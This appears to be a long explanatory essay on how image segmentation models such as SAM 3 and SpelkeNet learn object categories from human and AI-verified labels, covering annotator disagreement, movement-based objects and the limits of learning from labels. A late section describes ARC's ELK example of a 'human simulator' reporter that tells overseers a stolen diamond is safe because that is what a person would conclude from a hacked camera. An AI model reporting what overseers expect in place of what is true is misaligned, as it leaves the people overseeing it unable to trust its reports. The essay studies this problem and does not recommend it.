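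In phase 2, the researchers automated much of the checking by fine-tuning Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, on the verdicts from phase 1. The resulting "AI verifiers" made the same two checks, leaving the hardest cases to people. Language models also took over proposing phrases, including the hard negatives described earlier. During this phase, the team added 122 million pairs and retrained SAM 3 six times.

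In phase 3 the engine expanded to 15 datasets and rarer concepts, adding 19.5 million pairs. Phase 4 covered video, and people verified all the data, a total of 52,500 clips.

For still images, people did all the checking only in phase 1, which supplied about 3% of the pairs in the high-quality dataset. Meta also ran the mature engine without people to make a much larger synthetic dataset.

| SAM 3's image training data | Images | Masks | Source of the labels |
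|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality set | 5.2 million | 52 million | Models propose; people or AI verifiers check |
| External set | 9.3 million | 71 million | Existing datasets, with SAM 2 turning boxes into masks where needed |
| Synthetic set | 39.4 million | 1.4 billion | Models propose; only AI verifiers check |

About 92% of these masks come from the synthetic set, but its influence is smaller than that share suggests. The final stage of SAM 3's image training doesn't use it. In shorter test runs, a model trained only on the external set scored 23.7 on cgF1, the benchmark's combined score for presence and masks. Adding part of the synthetic set raised the score to 32.8, and adding the high-quality set instead raised it to 45.5. With all three, the score was 47.4. The high-quality data also resembles the benchmark more closely, so human checking accounts for only some of its advantage.

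### A catalogue from Wikidata

Meta built a catalogue of visual concepts, called the SA-Co ontology, to find gaps in its data. The catalogue is built from Wikidata, a free collaborative knowledge base. The researchers picked high-level entries such as "human" and "mammals" by hand and added everything filed beneath them. They sorted the resulting 22.4 million nodes into 17 top-level categories and 72 lower ones.

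About half of the nodes fall under "human". Insects and crustaceans have 1.7 million nodes, mammals 38,000, and furnishing and home only 2,700. These numbers reflect what Wikidata's contributors have catalogued, which differs greatly from what matters in a household.

However, the node counts don't set the proportions of the training data. A retrieval model and a Llama model matched each phrase to its node in the catalogue. The researchers used the catalogue to track coverage, search for pictures of rare things, and look up neighbouring concepts to use as hard negatives. A Wikidata contributor who files one kind of cat next to another may therefore influence which cats SAM 3 learns to tell apart.

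Meta also deliberately excluded some categories that people use to sort one another. During training, it sometimes presents slurs and judgements about people, such as "a smart person" or "a dull person", as phrases that match nothing in the picture.

### What "human" means when models do the checking

In COCO, a person drew each mask. In SA-1B, a model generated the masks after training on about 10 million masks made with people's help. In SAM 3's synthetic data, a mask counts as correct if a model predicts that people would have accepted it.

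Carion and colleagues tested these predictions on examples that several people had reviewed. They set aside one person's verdict and treated the majority verdict of the others as correct. When judging masks, individual people matched the majority 75.0% of the time, and the AI verifier did so 77.7% of the time. When judging whether any objects were missing, people matched the majority 81.8% of the time, and the AI did so 81.1% of the time.

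A verifier can beat individual annotators on this test without detecting anything they miss. Each person makes occasional slips and has some unusual opinions, and a model trained on millions of verdicts from many people averages these out. It also averages out minority readings, so if a quarter of annotators would have split the boots, a model that accurately predicts the majority never will.

The verdicts seem to carry over to new subjects fairly well. Carion and colleagues withheld all food and drink data from SAM 3 and its verifiers, then used both to label food pictures. As they added more of these labels, a model trained on them came to perform almost as well as one trained on labels that people had checked. Unchecked proposals helped much less. Both models also had high-quality data from other subjects, and without it the gap between machine-checked and human-checked labels was wider.

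People now spend the least time on phrases that don't apply to a picture, which mark where a category ends. In a timing test on food and drink phrases, AI verifiers cut the human time per phrase from 207 seconds to 152 when the phrase applied to the picture, and from 30 seconds to 6 when it didn't. Models propose most of the phrases that don't apply, and an AI verifier checks most of them. The resulting categories can still fairly be called human, since the verifiers were trained on human verdicts, but no person looked at most of the particular pictures that set the boundary between, say, a Siamese and a tabby.

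### One phrase, two readings

People also disagree about what a phrase covers. "Mouse" can mean the animal or the device, "mirror" may or may not include the frame, and "large circular shape" could apply to several things in one picture.

A model that trains on such data without any way of separating the readings learns to hedge. Suppose half the annotators include a mirror's frame and half leave it out. The model has one candidate mask for the glass alone and one for the glass with its frame. If a fraction q of the training examples treat a candidate as correct and the model gives it the score p, its average loss under ordinary cross-entropy is

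loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q. With q = ½, the model does best by giving each mask a score of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If it gave the glass alone a score of 0.9, its loss would be 0.11 when the annotator agreed and 2.30 when the annotator didn't, or 1.20 on average.

Carion and colleagues found that, without special handling, their model tended to return several valid but conflicting masks. Scores near 0.5 are also awkward for a user whose cut-off is 0.5, because a tiny change in the picture could change whether the model returns both masks, one or neither.

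Clicks can also be ambiguous, since a click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or the person wearing it. With only one output, SAM averages the possible masks and could produce something between the two. Producing several masks per click avoids this, and three are usually enough because nested objects seldom go deeper than a whole, a part and a part of that part.

Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with the strongest earlier click-based model on 23 datasets. SAM's most confident mask did better on 16 of them. When they instead used whichever of SAM's three masks best fitted the annotator's, SAM did better on all 23. This second comparison favours SAM, because the earlier model produced only one mask, but it shows that some of SAM's apparent errors were reasonable masks of a different object.

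SAM 3 deals with ambiguous phrases in a similar way. Its ambiguity head has two "experts", which score the candidate masks separately. For each training example, the system calculates both experts' losses and updates only the expert with the lower one:

loss = min(L₁, L₂)

If an annotator leaves out the mirror's frame and the experts' losses are 0.3 and 0.8, training changes only the expert with the loss of 0.3, making it more likely to leave frames out. Examples that include the frame train the other expert. A small classifier then learns to predict which expert will have the lower loss on a given picture, so SAM 3 can use one interpretation at a time.

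The researchers add this head after the rest of SAM 3 has finished training. It changes each candidate's score for matching the phrase but doesn't change the masks. It reduced overlapping objects by 15%. Two experts worked best, and training more than three was difficult. The classifier picks the reading an annotator would probably have used for that picture, and a user who wants the frame included has to say so or draw a box around an example.

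Meta kept annotators' disagreements in the benchmark. Except for the hard negatives, three people annotated each phrase in SA-Co/Gold without seeing SAM 3's masks, and all three versions count as correct.

### Region, language and class names

The photographs come from some parts of the world far more than others. Mintun and colleagues estimated where the pictures in three datasets were taken:

| Share of images | COCO | Open Images | SA-1B |
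|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 48.3% | 42.8% | 7.7% |
| Europe | 34.2% | 36.2% | 49.8% |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Africa | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Low-income countries | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

SA-1B has a smaller share of pictures from North America than earlier datasets, but Africa's share is little changed. The average number of masks per picture is similar in every region, between 94 and 108, so SAM at least doesn't find far fewer objects in pictures from poorer regions.

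They also tested how well SAM outlines different people. After one click, its average overlap with the correct mask was 54.4% for people whom annotators perceived as feminine and 55.7% for those perceived as masculine, a difference within the margin of error. They found no significant difference by skin tone, but some sign of bias by perceived gender when SAM outlined clothing. These tests compare the people who appear in pictures, so they can't show whether people from different places would divide a picture differently.

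In its documentation for SA-1B, Meta offers only the opinion that the annotators' backgrounds probably had no meaningful effect on the data. In response to the documentation form's question about patterns of disagreement, the team wrote that it had pointed out common mistakes in weekly meetings. This would make annotators more consistent but also remove some of the variation that a study of culture would need to measure.

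The role of language in these datasets has had even less scrutiny. LVIS's classes come from an English word database, and a language that distinguishes cups from mugs differently would give a different list. The difference wouldn't show in the masks alone, because a cup has the same outline whatever people call it.

Even in English, choosing a class and choosing its name are separate decisions. The name matters for text-prompted models because it is the prompt. *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks* (2024) describes a project that chose new names for individual segments in ADE20K and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. A model ranked the candidate names for each segment, and five people verified the choice. They saw the model's pick and three alternatives first, with the remaining candidates in a further menu. In a comparison on 200 segments, the ranking made them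 much faster. It may also have steered them towards the model's choices, as with the corrected masks in SA-1B.

People also organise categories into larger groups, and a model can learn the names without learning the groups. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) tested this by comparing a model's uncertainty with a human hierarchy. For each picture, the method adds up the model's probabilities for related classes, so the probability of "flower" is the sum for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. If a model gives "rose" 50% and "tulip" 45%, the species is uncertain but the probability of "flower" is 95%. If the probability is split between a rose and a red car, the prediction is still uncertain one level up.

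They applied this to an image classifier with 100 classes. Most of its mistakes didn't fit the human hierarchy, because it had learned to separate pictures by visual features such as colour, while the hierarchy groups things by biology and purpose.

The human hierarchy isn't always settled either. In the same project, four medical experts examined a dataset of hospital records and found that its grouping of diseases did not always match the World Health Organization's. Some of the discrepancies were known problems in the disease hierarchy, several of which the WHO had recently fixed.

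### Is the disagreement only at the edges?

All this disagreement may be at the edges of categories. People may argue about mirror frames and about whether a wolf-like animal is a dog, but they agree about ordinary dogs, and that agreement might be enough for a home robot.

Carion and colleagues' three sets of annotations allow a rough test. They compared people with each other in two ways, using only the phrases that all three had annotated:

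| Annotators compared | Presence (MCC) | Masks (pmF1) | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two who agree best on each phrase | 0.99 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Two at random | 0.87 | 63.4 | 55.5 |

The presence score of 0.99 is not very informative. When three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two of them always give the same answer, so the best pair will nearly always agree. The score of 0.87 for random pairs is more informative. If "present" and "absent" were equally common, it would mean that two people disagreed about one picture in fifteen. So people mostly agree on whether a thing is there at all.

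They agree much less about the masks. Two random annotators lose almost 37 points, and imprecise outlines probably explain only part of that. Masks that overlap by 85% pass eight of the mask score's ten thresholds, and those that overlap by 91% pass nine. If outlines were the only problem, and typical overlaps were in the 85–91% range found in earlier studies, people would score about 80 to 90. This estimate is crude, since small and crowded objects have lower overlaps, but it leaves a sizeable part of the loss unexplained. Carion and colleagues show examples that help explain the rest. Annotators differed over how many houses or pieces of broccoli a picture contained, and over whether a vehicle was a Jeep.

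People also disagree about common words. Even with the best pairs, their lowest presence score, 0.89, was on a set of common concepts such as "Jeep", "bunk bed" and "ballot box". Their score on food and drink, which includes specialist terms like "kefir", was 0.96. One explanation is that annotators look up a word they don't know but rely on their own sense of a familiar one.

*Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) measures disagreement over outlines and names separately. When the dataset's expert annotated 61 pictures again after six months, the names differed on 6.0% of pixels. Two outside annotators then labelled 20 pictures. The better of them differed from the expert's outlines on 7.9% of pixels, only slightly more than the expert had differed from their own earlier outlines. But the names differed on 14.9% of pixels, more than double the expert's own rate.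 The sample is small, and because the list of names was open-ended, some of these differences may be harmless, such as "car" against "vehicle".

Most of the agreement figures were also measured after some filtering. LVIS dropped names that only one person had used, and SAM 3's annotators could reject a phrase as too vague. Lin and colleagues could filter less when they compared seven experts, all co-authors, on which of COCO's categories were in a picture. The experts often disagreed, even though they were working from a list they had helped choose.

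The reply holds up best for whether a familiar kind of object is in the picture. It holds up less well for how many objects there are, where each one ends and which name fits. A robot that has to keep half a metre from "the dog" needs to know whether a dog is there, but also some of these other things, such as whether the lead trailing across the floor is part of the dog. Meta's guidelines for rating SAM's masks give annotators latitude on such points. One example, scored 7 to 9 out of 10, is a mask of a horse that includes all of its equipment, and the guidelines list this consistency as a strength.

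## Are labelled segments the objects people act on?

Annotators can disagree about whether a trailing lead is part of the dog. Another way to decide is to move the dog and see what moves with it. By that test, the collar goes with the dog and the carpet doesn't, whatever anyone calls them. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found that babies divide up what they see in roughly this way long before they know the names of things. Computer vision researchers now use the term "Spelke object" for a bounded group of physical matter that moves together when pushed.

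One objection to segmenters like SAM is that their masks follow names and visible edges, while a person who wants to lift something, or avoid knocking it over, needs to know what will move. A machine might therefore learn human labels thoroughly and still fail to identify the objects people handle.

### What babies group together

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, describes experiments in which four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. The researchers repeated the display until the babies' looking time had fallen by half, then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Babies tend to look longer at what seems new. If the two ends had moved together behind the block, the babies looked longer at the broken rod, which suggests that they had taken the partly hidden rod for one object. If the rod had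 stayed still, they looked at both displays equally.

Matching colours and textures made no difference to three-month-olds, who treated two motionless, touching objects as one thing even when they differed in colour, texture and shape. Adults who saw the same displays used colour and shape as well as movement.

Spelke explained the results with four principles. Objects move as connected wholes, they move separately from one another, they tend to keep their size and shape, and they tend to act on each other only on contact. Shadows violate some of these principles. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) note that shadows blend when they meet, and that a shadow moves with the object that casts it even at a distance.

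Similar evidence comes from people who gained their sight late. *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (Ostrovsky et al., 2009) reports on three people in India who had been blind from birth. One, treated at 29, took each fragment of two overlapping shapes for a separate thing, according to MIT News (2009). When the shapes moved, the three patients' success rate rose from close to zero to about 75%. After 10 to 18 months of seeing, they could also divide many still scenes into objects correctly.

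Three patients is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the infant studies. People seem to rely on movement first, then learn which colours and edges usually go with it. So the evidence only partly supports the objection, because experienced adults also rely on appearance.

### Poking a still picture

Nothing moves in a photograph, so a model that looks for Spelke objects has to predict what would move. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) did this by shifting a small patch of the picture and having a model fill in the rest of the next frame. The model gave a single prediction, which blurs the outcomes together when several are possible. For example, if someone pulls a person's hand, the arm may move alone or the whole person may follow.

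In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) built SpelkeNet to handle such cases. The network has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 7,000 hours of internet video and some standard video and 3D datasets. A separate program computed the optical flow between pairs of video frames, meaning how far each part of the picture moved and in which direction. SpelkeNet learned to predict this flow from the first frame, without any masks.

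To find an object, the researchers give SpelkeNet a photograph and specify that the camera is still, so that it doesn't attribute movement to the camera. For each location, the model assigns a probability to every possible movement. The researchers add up the probabilities of movements above a minimum size there, which gives a map of what is likely to move. A cup should score high on this map and a wall low.

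They then choose a point that is likely to move and apply a "virtual poke", an arrow that specifies how that point moves. SpelkeNet fills in the movement of everything else. The researchers repeat this with pokes in different directions and sample several outcomes for each one. Every pixel u then gets a score for how well its predicted movement agrees with the pokes:

score(u) = (1/R) Σᵣ fᵣ · dᵣ(u)

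R is the number of pokes, fᵣ is the arrow for poke r, and dᵣ(u) is the model's predicted movement of pixel u after that poke. The product is positive if the pixel moves the same way as the poke, zero if it moves at right angles to the poke or not at all, and negative if it moves the opposite way.

Suppose the family's dog is asleep on its bed and the researchers poke its back to the right, left, up and down, each time with an arrow of length 1. The model predicts that the dog's head will move 0.9 in the same direction for the sideways pokes and 0.7 for the others, so the head scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.8. It predicts that the bed will move 0.2 with the sideways pokes and stay still for the others, so the bed scores 0.1. It also predicts that a curtain in the background will drift 0.5 to the right after every poke. The curtain gets 0.5 for the poke to the right, −0.5 for the poke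 to the left and 0 for the other two, so it scores 0.

Finally, a standard method picks the cut-off that best separates high scores from low ones, and the pixels that score above it become the mask. Here the mask would contain the dog and its collar.

### How SAM compares

Venkatesh and colleagues give examples of SAM masks that don't correspond to anything that moves independently, such as logos on bottles, shadows and parts of camera lenses. Datasets organised by category include things that nobody can push, such as walls and sky.

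To measure the difference, the team built a test called SpelkeBench. They started with EntitySeg, a dataset of internet photographs in which annotators had outlined nearly everything. They removed background "stuff" such as sky and ground, then looked through the rest and removed things that don't move in practice, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They chose 500 varied images from what was left, and also drew masks themselves for 50 images from a robotics dataset.

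| SpelkeBench | SAM 2 | SpelkeNet |
|---|---|---|
| One click per object: average overlap | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| One click per object: recall | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| No clicks: average overlap | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| No clicks: recall | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| No clicks: precision | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| No clicks: F1 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Recall is the share of annotated objects that a model finds, and precision is the share of its masks that match an annotated object. Both are averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, and F1 combines them.

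SpelkeNet scores better on both measures with one click per object, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same scores for a successor model called PSI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.08 for its lead in overlap.

Without clicks, SAM 2 has much better recall and overlap but very low precision. It produces many masks, and the scoring program matches each annotated object to one of them. The average overlap of these matches is 0.68, the same as SpelkeNet achieves with a click. So one of SAM 2's masks usually outlines the movable object, but SAM 2 has difficulty selecting it.

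The 2026 paper has further evidence for this. The most confident of the masks that SAM 2 returns for a click had an average overlap of 0.62, a random one 0.59 and the least confident one 0.50. If there were three masks each time, the remaining one must have averaged about 0.65, since 3 × 0.590 − 0.623 − 0.501 = 0.646, though this is approximate because the random choices involve luck. Picking the best of the three for each object would have scored at least that much, which would remove most of SpelkeNet's lead. A user who sees the three masks can pick the best one, but a robot working alone can't.

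The way the team built SpelkeBench also favours SpelkeNet. A perfect mask of a wall counts as an error because the researchers excluded walls from the correct answers. SAM 2's precision of 0.11 therefore reflects a different definition of an object as well as any mistakes. The researchers also judged by eye, without physical tests, which things in the photographs would move if pushed. For the 500 internet photographs, they chose from masks that annotators had already drawn, so most of the movable objects in the test are labelled segments too.

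The team's other test, on photo editing, is less circular. It uses 3DEditBench, which some of the same researchers created and which has 100 real photographs. Each comes with a click on an object, an instruction to move or turn it, and a picture of the correct result. An editing program needs a mask that marks which pixels to move. If the mask covers only the label on a bottle, the program moves the label without the bottle.

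Venkatesh and colleagues tested four editing programs with masks from SAM and from SpelkeNet, and measured how much the object's position in the edited picture overlapped with its position in the correct one. SpelkeNet's masks did better with all four programs. With the best editor, the overlap was 0.78 using SpelkeNet's masks and 0.63 using SAM's, and the 2026 paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.22 for that improvement. This is good evidence that a single click on SAM often selects too little for moving an object.

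It is weaker evidence against labels, because a click doesn't include a name and SAM's training data had no names either. Neither paper tested SAM 3, where a user could type "bottle" and would probably get the whole bottle, or type "label" to get only the label.

### Movement depends on who is pushing

Movement seems to offer a definition of an object that doesn't depend on human conventions. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) formally defines two pieces of matter as part of the same object if, whenever a sequence of actions keeps one moving, the other's movement relative to it is close to zero compared with the overall movement. When a dog walks five metres and its tail swings 20 centimetres relative to its shoulders, the ratio is 0.2 / 5, or 4%, so the tail counts as part of the dog.

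The definition needs a list of possible actions, though, and Chen and colleagues tie that list to whatever is doing the pushing, such as human hands or a robot's gripper. A sofa that two adults can carry might be no more movable than the floor for a small household robot. Someone also has to choose the threshold for "close to zero".

SpelkeNet's training videos also reflect human choices. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that a language model wrote the search queries for the internet videos, starting from a list of human actions and adding sports, other physical activities and product reviews. SpelkeNet learned what moves together mostly from scenes that people thought worth filming.

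Movement doesn't determine the level of detail either. A laptop moves as one thing when someone carries it, but its lid moves separately when someone closes it. PSI can find such parts from a poke, with an average overlap of 0.41 on a test of hinged and jointed objects, compared with 0.29 for the next-best method. So a poke, like a click, can pick out either a part or a whole, and the user has to specify which.

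### Things people value that don't move

People also care about things that no one can push, such as houses, gardens and murals. A garden consists of soil, rooted plants and a few things that move separately, like pots and chairs, and its boundary may be a fence or only a line on a deed. SpelkeNet would probably not separate a mural from the bare plaster next to it, since neither moves when poked. SAM tends to outline printed designs, which is a fault when the task is to move a bottle, but a robot would need that kind of outline to avoid scrubbing off a mural.

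What people count as one object may depend on its purpose. In *Folk Mereology is Teleological*, Rose and Schaffer (2017) argue that purpose strongly influences whether people judge that things such as a paper plate between a plastic knife and a metal fork make up a single object, in this case a table setting. In Dink and Rips's experiments, reported in *Purpose-Based Thinking Affects Belief in the Existence of Everyday Objects*, intentions affected whether people judged that an everyday object existed at all. *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, a reply to Rose and Schaffer, questions whether purpose is the right explanation for these judgments. Whatever the explanation, a table setting is a problem for the movement-based view because it has a name and a use, but its parts move separately.

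### The dog, its collar and its bed

The two ways of dividing the scene differ on whether the dog's collar is a separate object. A movement-based mask includes the collar because it moves with the dog, and that suits a home robot that has to keep its distance. If the owners ask the robot to take the collar off, it needs the collar as a separate object. Spelke noticed the same problem with a horse and rider. Under her principles, there is no boundary between two things that touch and move together, so she thought people must also recognise particular kinds of object to see where one ends and the other begins. A text-prompted segmenter has some of this ability because "dog" and "collar" are separate phrases in its training data.

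The bed is a harder case. Venkatesh and colleagues found that when they poked an object at the bottom of a stack, SpelkeNet's mask also included everything resting on it. If the robot pokes the bed while the dog is asleep on it, the mask should cover both. Poking the dog, as in the earlier example, selects only the dog. So whether the dog and the bed count as one object depends on which one the robot pokes.

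Grouping the dog with its bed would be a poor way to inventory the room, but it is useful to a robot that is about to drag the bed aside to vacuum. An accurate mask for "dog bed" might leave out the dog, and the robot would then need some other way to work out that the dog will move too. The movement-based mask includes that information, but it doesn't distinguish the dog from a plush toy, which would move with the bed in the same way.

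The dog's bed may not even look like a bed. If the owners fold an old blanket and put it by the radiator for the dog, the blanket becomes the dog's bed. It moves exactly as it did before, and a segmenter may well still label it "blanket". The robot would have to learn from the owners, or from watching the dog, not to wash the blanket while the dog wants to sleep.

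## Do labels teach the object or the labeller's judgement?

If a segmenter labels the dog's folded blanket "blanket", it is probably giving the label that most annotators would have given it. Some people think a segmenter only ever learns to predict what annotators would mark, and finds dogs only because annotators usually mark dogs. The mathematics of training and an older argument about what labelled examples can teach both give this view some support.

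### What the training loss rewards

Suppose three annotators mask the same mirror. All three mark the glass, two of them also mark the frame, and nobody marks the wall. As with the whole masks in the earlier mirror example, a model trained with cross-entropy does best when its score p for a pixel equals the share of annotators who marked it. That is ⅔ for the frame, 1 for the glass and 0 for the wall. For any pixel, the best possible predictor gives

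p = P(an annotator marks this pixel, given the picture and the prompt)

This expression has no term for the mirror itself. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model's mask includes the frame. If one more annotator had left the frame out, the best score would be ⅓ and the mask would stop at the glass, though the mirror would be the same.

Annotators follow a dataset's instructions. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), which describes a Google dataset with boxes for 600 classes, reports that annotators in some parts of the world included the whole arm in a "human hand". To prevent such differences, the researchers drew correct boxes on two example pictures for every class, and annotators looked at these before each session. A model trained on the annotators' boxes learns to predict where people draw them after seeing those examples, so with different examples it could have learned to count the whole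 arm as part of the hand.

SAM 3 uses cross-entropy for its presence score, so the result applies directly to its score for whether a picture contains a dog. For masks, Carion and colleagues used the focal and Dice losses, which have different optimum scores. A common version of the focal loss pulls the best score for the mirror's frame towards a half, to about 0.56. The Dice loss favours the majority's outline. If the glass has 8,000 pixels and the frame 2,000, a mask with the frame has an average Dice loss of 0.037 over the three annotators, and a mask without it has 0.074. These losses combine the annotators' marks in different ways, but they all compare the mask only with those marks.

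This matters less when annotators are right. If they all mark exactly the dog, predicting their marks is the same task as finding the dog, and a model may have to learn a lot about dogs to do it well. The result also covers only the kinds of pictures that come up in training, because the model's scores on other pictures don't affect its training loss.

### The argument of "Magical Categories"

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* (2008) that labels don't settle the most important cases. He was disputing Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build what they learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness would reward them. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build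 a superintelligence, its recogniser would be better than people at reading expressions and certainly wouldn't mistake a molecular smiley for a smile.

Yudkowsky distinguishes telling two pictures apart from classifying new ones. A program can tell a photograph of a tank from one of a forest just by comparing their pixels. To sort new photographs into smiles and non-smiles, it needs a rule, and the photographs don't show which rule the user has in mind.

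A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such pictures. If a concept is any rule that sorts all of them into "yes" and "no", there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

The same argument is easier to follow with black-and-white pictures of two by two pixels. There are 16 such pictures and 65,536 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". If someone labels 10 of the pictures, 64 of those ways still fit every label. For each of the six unlabelled pictures, 32 of the 64 give "yes" and 32 give "no", so the labels alone provide no information about it. How a learner sorts the unlabelled pictures depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others.

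That preference may not match what the user wants. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that may not be true, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 100 photographs, and it correctly classified all of another 100. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. It passed their test because the test photographs had the same flaw.

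Under Hibbard's proposal, the training data might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smileys. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles would fit those labels just as well as a rule that doesn't. People find it obvious which rule is right, and Yudkowsky thinks this is because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks might just as readily count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

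The essay's last case is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over her life support. A machine couldn't learn whether switching off that support was murder from correctly labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the moral considerations it raises had no effect on the labels.

The smile and Schiavo cases call for different answers. A learner with the right inductive bias could classify molecular smileys correctly from its existing labels. In the Schiavo case, people had not yet made the decision, so no inductive bias could recover it. A learner might happen to produce the answer they would later reach, but the labels wouldn't show that it had.

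### Two ways to fit the same labels

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described two things a model could learn from the same set of labels. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases they can judge themselves.

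A reporter could be a "direct translator", which answers from the predictor's information about the room, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would reach from the same video. The two give identical answers whenever people judge correctly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares them on two situations that look the same on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator reports that the diamond is safe in both, while the direct translator reports the theft.

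For the home robot, the difference would look like this:

| In front of the robot | Truthful answer to "Is there a dog?" | What a person would conclude from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The family's dog, in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A cartoon dog on a cereal box | No | No |
| A life-size photograph of a dog, seen from the front | No | Yes |
| A screen that fills the view with video of a dog | No | Yes |
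| The dog, completely hidden under a blanket | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last three rows, where a person who saw only the picture would give the wrong label. Training on such labels favours the human simulator. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of plush toys, and 50 of the toys are so lifelike that annotators labelled them as dogs. A model that identified every toy correctly would disagree with 50 labels, so it would have a higher loss than a model that predicted the annotators' labels perfectly.

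ARC's reporter has more information available to it than a segmenter does. ARC's predictor forecast what the hacked camera would show, so it must have represented the theft in some way. A segmenter looking at a single photograph has only the pixels that the annotator saw. If the real dog and the printed one produce the same pixels, no segmenter can tell them apart, whatever labels it learned from. Whether labels teach the object or the labeller's judgement matters more when a model can detect things that people miss, such as the fine dots of a printed poster, or when it has other sensors.

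### A printed dog, a toy dog and a dog on a screen

Annotators often label a picture of a dog as a dog because their instructions tell them to. In Open Images, they label drawings, cartoons and statues with the ordinary class name and add a flag for "depiction". The flag is on 5.45% of the training boxes, or roughly 800,000. The documentation for an extension of the dataset, shown in *Data Cards* (2022), defines a flagged object as a depiction "and not a real physical instance". A model trained on the class names without the flag would learn to label a statue of a dog as a dog.

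Carion and colleagues list Open Images and pictures from the National Gallery of Art among the sources of SAM 3's training data. Any dog that annotators masked in one of the gallery's paintings was a painter's depiction of a dog.

Other annotation rules leave depictions out. CVAT, which makes annotation software, advises leaving people and objects on posters, screens and packaging unlabelled by default. Some older guidelines told annotators to label things on posters if they were photorealistic but not if they were cartoons. Under that rule, a photorealistic poster of a dog, the kind most likely to fool a robot, would be labelled as a dog.

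Whether a depiction of an object should count as the object depends on the task. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015) describes a collection of images of 50 kinds of object, about half photographs and half artwork, found with searches such as "horse cartoon" and "horse child drawing". It was built to test whether programs could recognise a horse however someone had depicted it. *DASH* (2025), a paper on objects that AI models wrongly report in pictures, counts a detector's failure to recognise comic and plush mice as an error, but a robot guarding a pet mouse should ignore plush ones.

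SAM 3's test results suggest that it often labels a depiction of an object as the object itself. It scores 56.4 for boxes on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, a variant that includes cartoons, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. COCO-O counts a drawn dog as a dog, so a model that scores well on it could lead the home robot to mistake a picture for a real dog. It isn't clear how often this would happen, because controlled tests of text-prompted segmenters on toys, posters and screens are hard to find. A useful test would film the same dog live, as a life-size print and on a screen, from the same positions.

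A sentence can distinguish a real cat from a picture of one, a distinction that a mask labelled "cat" leaves out. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) describes a method for checking whether AI models describe objects that aren't in a picture. The method uses a language model to classify mentions that don't assert an object is present. It puts "a picture of a cat" in a category for depicted things, separate from claims about real cats. A robot could use this distinction by prompting its segmenter with "toy dog" and "poster" as well as "dog", and ignoring any dog inside the toy and poster masks. This would exclude a toy only if the segmenter had learned to tell it from a dog.

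### Does the number of possible concepts matter?

The number of possible concepts is the easiest part of Yudkowsky's argument to answer, because no learner treats them all as equally likely. In the example of the two-by-two pictures, if a learner considers only rules that depend on the colour of a single pixel, it has 8 rules to choose from instead of 65,536. Three well-chosen labels are then enough to find the right one.

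People also learn concepts from very few examples. Open Images reports that it was enough to show annotators two correct boxes per class, plus some common mistakes for a fifth of the classes. The annotators already shared most of the researchers' idea of a hand, so the examples only had to show where a hand ends.

Segmenters show some of the same ability. SAM 3 scores 42.6 cgF1 on one part of its benchmark, where 57% of the phrases don't appear in its high-quality, external or video training data. It scores 54.1 on SA-Co/Gold, where only 7% of the phrases are missing from that data. The two parts differ in other ways, and some of the new phrases may have appeared in captions or synthetic data SAM 3 was trained on. Still, a model that had only memorised its labelled examples would score much lower on the first part.

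This reply refutes the number but not the conclusion. Yudkowsky already accepted that supervised learning depends almost entirely on inductive bias, and the network in the tank story had a strong bias towards brightness. The important question is whether a model's biases match those of the people who use it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects them to match for many everyday concepts because of the natural abstractions mentioned earlier.

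### What language models have changed

Readers have continued the dispute in the essay's comments, citing newer systems. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Critics point out that networks have since learned to play from game records, and that the leading chess program, Stockfish, now uses a network trained on board positions. One critic asked a language model about the molecular smileys and reports that it answered as a person would.

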